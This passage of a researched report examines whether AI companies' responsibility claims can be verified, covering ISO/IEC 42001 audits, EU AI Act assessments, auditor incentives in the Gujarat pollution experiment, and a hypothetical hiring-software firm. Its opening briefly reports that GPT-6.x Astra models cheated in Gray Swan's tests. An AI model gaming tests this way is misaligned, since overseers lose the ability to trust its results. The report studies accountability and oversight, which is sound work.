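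OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests a few weeks later. That fits the explanation that OpenAI used the extra time to fix the problem. To test this explanation properly, an outsider would need to run the same scenarios on GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic is safe

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers, people who want AI development to go faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the main charge that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers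 also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it came first in FLI's Index, with the highest or joint-highest grade in all six areas. Three other leading developers had also weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic has argued that a unilateral pause would do little good if less careful competitors carried on, and could let them set the pace.

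The two sides agree on most of the facts but use different criteria. One compares Anthropic with other developers, and Anthropic does well by that standard. The other asks whether any company should be building such systems with current safeguards, and being more careful than a competitor doesn't answer that question. Max Tegmark, who heads FLI, signed the statement although his institute had ranked Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, since FLI describes even its highest-scoring companies as far from adequate, and its experts gave Anthropic a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks.

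An auditor could settle parts of the dispute, such as whether Anthropic carries out the outside reviews described in its framework and whether its safeguards work as it says. The argument about racing is harder to audit because it depends on what other companies would do if Anthropic stopped.

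## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an EU conformity assessment verify

In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The certificate is stronger evidence than a survey or a search of public documents because an outside auditor with access to internal records examined part of how Anthropic manages AI. But such audits mainly check how a company runs its AI work, so it can pass even if its AI behaves badly.

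### A standard for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which isn't software. It is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), has the same text and shows how much the organisation decides for itself. Larkfield would need to do the following:

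1. Set the scope of the system, meaning the activities it covers.
2. Write an AI policy, set objectives, and choose criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
3. Assess the risks, and assess what its software could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.
4. Choose controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks, and list them in a "statement of applicability".
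5. Run the system, audit it internally, have top managers review it, and correct what goes wrong.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and giving people a way to report concerns. Larkfield must compare its own controls with this list, but it can leave out listed controls if it justifies each exclusion. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* accurately tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The main requirements, such as assessing risks and conducting internal audits, are mandatory.

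The standard's guidance gives fairness as an example of an objective. An organisation that adopts it should consider fairness when it writes specifications, collects data, and trains and tests the model. The guidance also suggests setting acceptable error rates, but it gives no figures and doesn't say that the rates should be equal for men and women.

### How a company gets a certificate

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Certification companies do that, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Anthropic's certifier was Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits in the United States.

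The certifier and the company first agree on the scope and length of the audit. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives typical lengths. If Larkfield had 40 people working on AI and counted as a developer, its audit would take about six auditor days. Six eight-hour days would allow at most about an hour and a quarter for each of the 38 controls, so the auditor has to work from samples.

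The certifier must also ask whether the company will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the system properly without it, the audit can't go ahead until the company grants access.

The initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and decides whether it is ready for the second. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from the certifier LRQA describes a first-stage visit of about two days that includes a review with top managers and planning for stage two. In stage two, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to see whether the company does what its documents describe.

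A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before the certifier issues a certificate, the company must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. People who didn't carry out the audit make the final decision on certification.

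Certificates last three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. These audits needn't cover the whole system. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, passed its first in November 2025 with no findings, as Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

The newer ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. They may not advise their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, carry out those clients' internal audits, or outsource the certification work. Each auditor needs 24 hours of audit training and at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes a form for checking certifiers against these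 rules clause by clause, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026).

The leader of an audit team should normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after 2025, three information security audits can count instead. This exception is understandable for a new standard, but some team leaders may therefore have little experience of auditing AI management.

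### Which developers hold certificates, and for what

Several large AI developers hold certificates, and most of them name particular products in the scope:

- **Amazon:** the first certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and the services Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, according to Patil.
- **Google:** Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud.
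- **IBM:** the Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.
- **Microsoft:** Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. A separate Microsoft announcement adds Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- **Salesforce:** its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI, according to Salesforce.

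Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system" without naming products. An Anthropic support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, lists the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), doesn't give the certificate's scope either. A reader would need the certificate itself to find out whether it covers, for example, the models that Anthropic uses only internally.

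OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists certificates for information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may still have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and lacking one wouldn't be evidence of worse AI, since companies sometimes seek certificates because customers ask for them.

A certificate doesn't transfer to customers. If Larkfield built its software on Amazon Bedrock, it couldn't claim Amazon's certificate as its own. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* explains that customers are not "automatically certified by association", although Amazon's certificate may make it easier for them to get their own.

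Companies' descriptions of their audit results also need careful reading. Gauthier and Derek Leist report that IBM's audit took under three months and found "zero non-conformities". Le Hors and Leist, in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, report "zero major non-conformities", which would be true even if the auditor had found several minor ones. Without the audit report, an outsider can't tell which description is more accurate.

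### A certified company with unequal error rates

Suppose Larkfield has a certificate covering its ranking software, and the auditor arrives for the annual visit. The software still rejects 25% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, a gap of 15 percentage points. The table shows how an auditor might apply the standard, depending on what Larkfield has done about the gap.

| What the auditor finds | Is it a nonconformity? |
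|---|---|
| Larkfield set a limit of five points, found the gap and delayed the release to fix it | No |
| It set a limit of five points but skipped the required test for the last three releases | Yes |
| It found the gap and released the software anyway, with no record of who decided or why | Yes |
| It found the gap, and the responsible manager accepted the risk in writing under the company's own criteria | Probably not |
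| It set a limit of 20 points and documented its reasons | Probably not |
| Its impact assessment never considered whether the software might harm one group more than another | Probably, because the assessment has to cover consequences for groups |

The auditor would record the skipped tests as a nonconformity, probably a major one after three releases, and Larkfield would have to find the cause and correct it. Larkfield wouldn't immediately lose its certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier suspends a certificate if the system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if the company refuses the surveillance audits. If Larkfield still didn't fix the problem in the time allowed, usually six months, the certifier would withdraw the certificate or remove the software from its scope.

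If Larkfield resumed testing, it could find the same gap every time, have a manager accept the risk in writing, and quite possibly keep the certificate for the full three years. An auditor could object if the gap seemed illegal, since the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But it may be hard to say whether a particular gap breaks the law, and a certifier can't rule on that as a court can.

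The gap could also fall outside the certificate's scope. If Larkfield's certificate covered only its customer service chatbot, the auditor would have no reason to look at the ranking software.

### The case for and against certification

The best argument for certification is that it makes a company show evidence to someone else every year. In Fifth Quadrant's Australian survey, many more respondents agreed that people could challenge their AI's use or results than reported a formal process for doing so. Unlike a survey, a certifier can investigate that difference by asking to see the process and a sample of complaints. Annual visits also make it harder for teams to write their records after the fact, though an auditor who sees only finished documents could still be fooled.

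Certification also requires managers to assign roles, approve the plan for treating risks and accept any remaining risk, which makes it hard for people to disown their responsibilities. If Larkfield's software later harms applicants, the records should show who knew about the gap and who accepted it. Those records could help a regulator or a court even if the certifier never objected.

The main argument against certification is that a company can manage a bad product in a well-documented way. ISO/IEC 42006 partly reflects this problem, since it requires each certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. Marketing can blur the distinction between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Gauthier and Leist write that the certification validates that Granite "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI",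 which sounds like a finding about the models, but the certificate is for the system IBM uses to manage them.

Readers also learn little from the certificate alone. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't have to include any test results, whereas New York's bias audits, despite their faults, give the public selection rates for each group. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, but readers need to see the statement itself to know which controls the company left out. SAP, the German software company, publishes its statement, and Microsoft makes its audit report available through an online portal.

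The companies' announcements don't show whether certified companies build better AI. Anthropic, IBM and Amazon describe their certificates as evidence of responsible practices, but none compares its systems' failures before and after certification. Even that comparison would be weak, because models change for many other reasons. A stronger study would track error rates or incidents at similar companies with and without certificates, and account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

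### The EU's two routes for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. The assessment checks a particular system against the Act's requirements, so it comes closer to examining the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. But for most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside assessor.

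Under the first route, internal control, the provider carries out the assessment itself, which ISO/IEC calls a first-party assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation for compliance with the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If all requirements are met, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

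Under the second route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments. It can get access to the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, so the concerns about impartiality apply here too.

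Article 43 of the Act determines which route a provider may use.

| Type of high-risk system | Route |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | Internal control |
| Biometric systems, such as those for recognising faces at a distance, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider's choice of internal control or a notified body |
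| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | The assessment that applies to the product, which often involves a notified body |

Larkfield's software is for hiring, so Larkfield would assess it itself. The Act requires the company to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them, but sets no maximum difference in error rates. Larkfield could sign the declaration despite the 15-point gap, either because it overlooked the gap or because it decided its measures were appropriate. No outsider has to check its work before the software goes on sale, though national authorities can later inspect the documentation and data and fine companies that break the rules.

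A notified body would have a better chance of finding the gap, because it could test the software separately on men and women. It would still have to decide how large a gap is too large. Detailed technical standards could help, but the EU has had trouble finishing them on time.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.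 The delay gives Larkfield 16 more months to complete its assessment. If Larkfield starts selling its software in Europe before 2 December 2027, the rules will cover that software only after a significant design change.

The amendment may also make bias easier to measure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis under data protection law for processing certain data to detect bias.

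A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If there are no suitable standards or Commission specifications for a biometric system, the provider has to use a notified body, so a delay in writing them could lead to more outside assessment.

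ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but that doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN, a European standards body, approved the text of ISO (2023) without changes in March 2026. The Act's quality management requirements cover legal compliance and risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set many of its own objectives and risk criteria. The European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management requirements, and released a draft for comment in October 2025. Larkfield could reuse many of its ISO/IEC 42001 records for the AI Act, but its certificate wouldn't show that it complied with the Act.

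### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act deals separately with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers don't have to use either route for the models themselves, although a high-risk system built on one still needs its own assessment. The Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. The Omnibus didn't change the start date for this enforcement, and ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer that the office's full enforcement role would begin on 2 August 2026.

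Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and fine them if they don't comply. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or it needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model's programming interface or source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

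The outside testing that leading developers arrange depends on their goodwill for access. These powers address that weakness, because an expert whom the Commission appoints would have legal backing. However, the Commission chooses when to use these powers, and the Act doesn't require it to evaluate every new model.

Routine outside testing comes instead from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

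The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. The second is when it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are few specialist evaluators.

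Developers report the results to the AI Office but must publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore learn that an outside evaluator disagreed with a developer without the public finding out.

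## Why self-assessments and outside findings diverge

In several of the six cases so far, outsiders reached less favourable conclusions than the companies did. The size of the difference is clear only for Epic's sepsis model.

| Case | Claim | Evidence set against it | Strength of the comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian organisations | High confidence in 13 areas of responsible AI | The same respondents' lists of practices | Weak, because both sides are self-reports | Confidence was 3 to 35 points higher |
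| New York hiring tools | Some vendors and auditors said tools were unbiased or had "passed" | 116 published bias audits | Moderate, because employers decide what to publish and many applicants' data is missing | 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8, but the true gap is unknown |
| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospitals | Strong, because a customer tested it on real patients | AUC of 0.63, which is 0.13 to 0.20 lower |
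| White House commitments | 16 companies promised to take certain steps | The companies' published documents | Weak, because silence doesn't show inaction | Companies earned 53% of the points |
| Leading AI developers | Their models posed little risk of certain harms | Outside testers and reviewers | Moderate, because developers control access | Broad agreement on some models, with no measured gap |
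| ISO/IEC 42001 holders | They manage AI according to the standard | An auditor's samples of internal records | Strong for management, weak for how the AI behaves | Certificates don't give one |

A 35-point gap in a survey, a fall of 0.13 in an AUC and a missing point on a rubric have no common unit, so we can't average them. The cases also aren't a random sample of AI companies, so we can't use them to estimate a single figure for how much companies overstate their responsibility.

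### Studies that match both assessments

Researchers could estimate how often companies overstate their responsible AI maturity by choosing companies at random, collecting their self-assessments, and having independent auditors check the same systems against the same criteria at about the same time. No such study seems to exist, though a small one would be easy to miss. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggests that such a study would be feasible. It describes a prototype in which assessors use a maturity scale to grade both how a team built a system and how the system performs. A company could grade itself on the same scale before the assessors do.

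In public health, countries must rate their own ability to detect and contain outbreaks every year, and since 2016 they have also been able to volunteer for an evaluation by a mix of domestic and outside experts. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of self-ratings and expert evaluations from 93 countries, with both from the same year in each pair. Both tools use five levels, which the researchers converted to a 100-point scale at 20 points per level.

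On average, countries rated themselves 13 points higher than the evaluators did. The gap was 20 points in 2016–2017 but only 6 in 2022–2023, after the World Health Organization (WHO) had revised both tools and increased the number of closely matched indicators from 11 to 28. This suggests part of the original gap came from asking different questions.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because different countries took part in each period. Of the nine indicators that appeared in every edition, seven showed a statistically significant gap at first and only one did by the end. But the sample also shrank from 52 evaluations to 22, which makes a gap of any given size harder to detect. Everyone who wrote the study works for WHO, which designed both tools.

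Hospitals provide more evidence that people overrate their own work. In *A mixed methods multiple case study to evaluate the implementation*, seven of nine hospitals overestimated how closely they followed a protocol for colorectal cancer surgery. The study also cites a 1999 review by Adams that put the overestimate of guideline adherence at 27 percentage points.

Even a critical self-assessment can be too generous. *A Retrospective, Longitudinal External Study of the robustness and reproducibility* compared a hospital's own audit of its antibiotic prescriptions with an outside assessment. Of 128 prescriptions meant to prevent infection after surgery, the hospital judged that 73% broke the guidelines, and the outside assessors judged that 91% did.

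US defence contractors could have provided a much larger comparison. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) describes a scheme in which contractors score their own cybersecurity and the government can then assess them in more depth using the same scoring method. In a survey of 302 contractors reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average score rose from 33 to 51 out of 110 in a year, while the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Independent assessments for some contractors were due to begin in November 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that the Trump administration suspended that phase in July.

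### Different definitions, test data and dates

Two assessors who define the same thing differently can disagree without either making a mistake. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria.

Mismatched definitions can also make companies look more overconfident than they are. CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* contrasts the organisations that said they could pass an AI compliance audit with the 27% that reported fully mature governance. Both figures are self-reported, and an organisation might pass a compliance audit without fully mature governance, so the 47-point gap doesn't show how many were wrong about passing.

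Unrepresentative test data can make an accurate figure misleading. This happened in the New York audits that used random scores, and perhaps with Workado's AI-text detector. Buyers can check for this problem by running the product on their own data.

A system may also change after the assessment, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly. If Larkfield tested its software in January and added a feature in March, a bad result in April wouldn't show that the January result was wrong. To check the January result, an auditor would have to retest that version, which Larkfield would need to have kept.

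### How managers lose sight of the work

Managers can mistake having a policy for following it. In the Australian survey, nearly every organisation had an AI standard or guideline, but the average organisation had implemented less than a third of the listed practices.

Deng and colleagues found many reasons why policies don't turn into practice. Most of the papers they reviewed report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are often badly understaffed, and companies assign engineers and data scientists to building models first. Those who do the work often have to fit it into schedules and budgets set by product teams. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. In two recent studies, by Lancaster and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, practitioners said they had time only for superficial bias checks.

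Larkfield could truthfully report that it tests every release for bias even if one engineer spends only an afternoon on each test. An auditor who repeated the test with more time and data might find a serious problem. The report would still be true, but readers would probably have imagined a more thorough test.

Small companies seem to find this work harder. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups struggle more than large technology companies to find time and support for it. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), organisations with at least 1,000 employees averaged 47 out of 100, and those with 20 to 99 employees averaged 40. These scores fit Deng and colleagues' interviews, but they don't show that small companies overrate themselves more than large ones do.

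Some companies may also adopt procedures mainly because they look good to regulators. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and compare it with Edelman's research on US anti-discrimination law. When the law was vague, employers set up formal procedures that courts accepted as evidence of care, even if the employers' treatment of staff hadn't changed. Deng and colleagues suspect something similar is happening in responsible AI, but they haven't measured how common it is.

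An internal audit department could catch some of these problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks almost never give internal auditors a role. Microsoft scored highest on this, at 50%. G42, an Emirati technology company, scored 25% for promising independent internal audits of compliance with its policy. Such audits would show whether staff follow the policy, but not whether the policy controls the risks.

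Surveys may add to the problem by questioning senior people, who may know the company's policies better than its test results. Fifth Quadrant surveyed people who influence their organisation's AI strategy, while Reuel and colleagues and BCG's *Many Large Organizations Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* (2021) surveyed senior executives. Technical staff often have no training in explaining fairness test results to managers, according to Deng and colleagues, so poor results may not reach the person who fills in the survey.

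This explanation is plausible but untested. None of these surveys compared the answers of executives and engineers at the same company. People close to the work can be wrong too, like the data scientist who immediately told researchers that a project raised no possible concerns.

### Selective disclosure and incentives

What companies choose to publish can make them look better or worse. New York employers that didn't post their bias audits may have made hiring tools look fairer, while developers that said nothing about protecting their model weights lost points. Wang and colleagues point out that other projects that score AI companies are also limited by what the companies disclose.

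NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warns in *Independent Evaluations* that pressure to open internal evaluations to outsiders may discourage rigorous self-examination. It also says that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be, so it doesn't regard private self-assessment as enough.

People can also have a financial reason to report good results. *Evaluating concordance between government administrative data and externally collected data* (Phillips, Singhal and colleagues, 2019) compared two sets of figures for 40 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India. Government-hired interviewers collected the first set, and independent data collectors asked the same questions several months later. The government pays nearly three times as much for a caesarean or a sterilisation as for an ordinary birth.

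| Average per facility | Government data | Independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Caesareans in three months | 535 | 76 |
| Sterilisations in three months | 287 | 44 |
| All deliveries in three months | 974 | 914 |
| Beds in the postnatal ward | 47 | 22 |
| Types of vaccine available | 4.7 | 5.5 |

A real change over a few months is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in caesareans, especially when total births were similar. Incentives can't explain all the discrepancies, because the government data also overstated the number of postnatal beds, which earned no such payment, and understated the supply of vaccines.

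AI companies have comparable incentives, since a good responsible AI score may help them win contracts. The six cases don't show how much those incentives affect the scores, because none compares companies that would gain from a high score with similar companies that wouldn't.

### Auditors who pleased their clients

Outside assessors also make mistakes, as the impossible ratios in many New York audits show. Even when insiders and outsiders agree, both can be wrong. Bishowkarma and colleagues note that neither countries' self-ratings nor the outside evaluations were clearly associated with how the countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic.

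An auditor may also slant a report to keep a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an audit every year. Each plant normally chose its own auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then $480). That was less than it would usually cost to take and analyse all the required samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

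The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed under the old one. (They drew the groups from a longer list, then removed plants that didn't need an audit, applying the same rules to both groups.) The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
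- **Payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a typical audit.
- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about 10 days after the auditor.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

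Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than back-checks showed. The new system reduced this false compliance by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so better incentives, rather than better firms, seem to explain most of the change.

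Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

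Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but usually did so when pollution was more than 10 times the limit. An honest audit was therefore riskiest for the worst polluters.

### How far the experiment applies to AI

Many AI auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the company they examine chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI developers will shop around for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat experiment shows that this worry is reasonable, but nobody has made similar back-checks of AI auditors' work, so we don't know how often they give false reports.

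Some AI audits would be easy to check. A second auditor could recalculate a New York impact ratio from the same applicants' records and find any difference within days. A judgement that a developer's safety procedures are adequate would be much harder to check, because two honest experts might disagree. AI often lacks the legal limits and standard measuring methods that exist for pollution.

Random assignment of auditors may also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. Auditors need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive, such as financial auditing.

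Honest audits may have less effect where bad results carry no penalty. Under Local Law 144 alone, an employer could receive a more accurate audit and change nothing.

The experiment also can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomize them separately. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that the people doing the back-checks could eventually collude with auditors.

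### Honest error or misrepresentation

A self-assessment can be wrong without being a lie. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes an unusually well-documented case from cybersecurity. In January 2021, the contractor gave the US government a self-assessed score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

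The original score could have been an honest mistake. Leaving it in place for the following 11 months is harder to see as one, because the company knew about the consultant's result. The company admitted these facts when it settled.

The same kinds of evidence would help an investigator at Larkfield.

| What the investigator checks | Suggests honest error | Suggests misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
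| Records from when Larkfield made the claim | Staff had misread a test or used the wrong data | Staff had a result that contradicted the claim |
| Response to a correction | Larkfield investigates and updates the claim | Larkfield keeps advertising the old result |
| Pattern of mistakes | Some make Larkfield look worse | They favour Larkfield, especially where money is at stake |
| Results near a pass mark | They fall on both sides | Far too many are just inside it |
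| Choice of measure | Larkfield chose it before the test | Larkfield changed it after a bad result and didn't say so |

The first two rows are the most informative because they concern what the company knew. Outsiders often can't see evidence of this without a whistleblower or a legal demand for documents, and the cybersecurity case involved both. The other rows can have innocent explanations. Optimistic managers may make mistakes that nearly all favour their company, and a plant could deliberately keep its pollution just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues could reject the explanation about pollution because the back-checks didn't show the same cluster just below the limit.

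Companies sometimes make claims about their systems without testing them. IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias" may be an example. A company that does this may not know its claim is false, but the claim is still not an honest mistake, because the company had no reasonable basis for making it.

Most of the AI cases don't include enough evidence to judge anyone's intentions. Different definitions of sepsis could explain part of the gap between Epic's self-assessment and the outside findings, and Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces all settled before a court could examine the allegations.

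### Self-assessments that held up

Epic's figures for its deterioration tool and for version 2 of its sepsis model were close to what outsiders found, and at least one health system got a better result from version 2 than Epic had reported.

Hospitals' reviews of their own records can be accurate too. *A WHO-HPH operational program versus usual routines for implementing clinical health promotion* compared internal audits of 850 medical records with an external audit of 64. It found no significant differences in how well staff had documented and treated health risks. With only 64 records in the external audit, a small difference could have been missed, but a very large one would probably have shown up.

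It is harder to find an AI company that was clearly too hard on itself. The self-ratings in Fifth Quadrant's online tool were modest, but nobody checked the practices behind them. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra harshly enough to shelve it, though no outsider has published a test showing whether that judgement was too strict. In FLI's survey, OpenAI was more modest about its safety framework than Google DeepMind was about its own and got the higher grade, but OpenAI may have been right about how much work remained.

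## Standards that would make claims of responsibility verifiable

Larkfield's managers write on the company's website, "We test our models for bias." A single cursory test would make that true, whatever the result. Outsiders can't check whether Larkfield deserves credit for its testing until the company makes a claim that could turn out to be false.

### Rewriting one vague claim

Suppose Larkfield has revised its software since its second team found the 15-point gap in error rates. Its managers first write, "We tested version 4.2 of our ranking software for bias in June 2026." An outsider could ask for the records, but the sentence would be true even if the software had failed. They then add, "and found that it treats men and women fairly." That gives a result, but Larkfield could have picked whichever measure of fairness the software satisfied. In the third version, they write that the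 software rejected qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other, a claim that test results could show to be false because it specifies a measure and a limit.

A small test might still not show whether the gap is within the limit. Suppose the software rejects 40 of 400 qualified men (10%) and 50 of 400 qualified women (12.5%). The gap is 2.5 points, but its 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who was sampled, runs from about 2 points in women's favour to 7 points against them. With 2,000 qualified people of each sex and the same rejection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.5 and 4.5 points against women, which is within the limit.

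Larkfield runs the larger test and publishes this:

> Between 1 and 12 June 2026, an outside laboratory tested version 4.2 of our ranking software on the CVs of 5,000 men and 5,000 women who had applied for warehouse jobs in Britain. The laboratory used the settings and cutoff we recommend for such jobs. The software rejected 10% of qualified men and 12.5% of qualified women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.5 to 4.5 points, within the five-point limit we published on 1 May. The laboratory will keep the CVs, the recruiters' judgements and the scores until June 2029, and any accredited auditor may inspect them and repeat the test. This claim expires on 12 June 2027, or as soon as we change the model, settings or cutoff.

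| Part of the claim | How an outsider could find it false |
|---|---|
| System and version | The laboratory tested different software or settings |
| Population | Many of the CVs came from office workers |
| Metric | A recount gives different rejection rates |
| Threshold | Larkfield set the limit after seeing the results |
| Date | The laboratory's logs show a test in another month |
| Evidence and who may inspect it | The laboratory has lost the CVs or turns an accredited auditor away |
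| Expiry | Larkfield still advertises the result after changing the model |

The claim doesn't cover race, age or employers that choose their own cutoffs, but readers can now see that it doesn't.

A verifiable claim can still describe a bad product, as it would have if Larkfield had published a limit of 20 points for the old software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify the company's claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards as well as its own policies. NTIA similarly recommends that audits cover whether a system performs as claimed and suits its purpose, and whether the company has reduced the risks enough.

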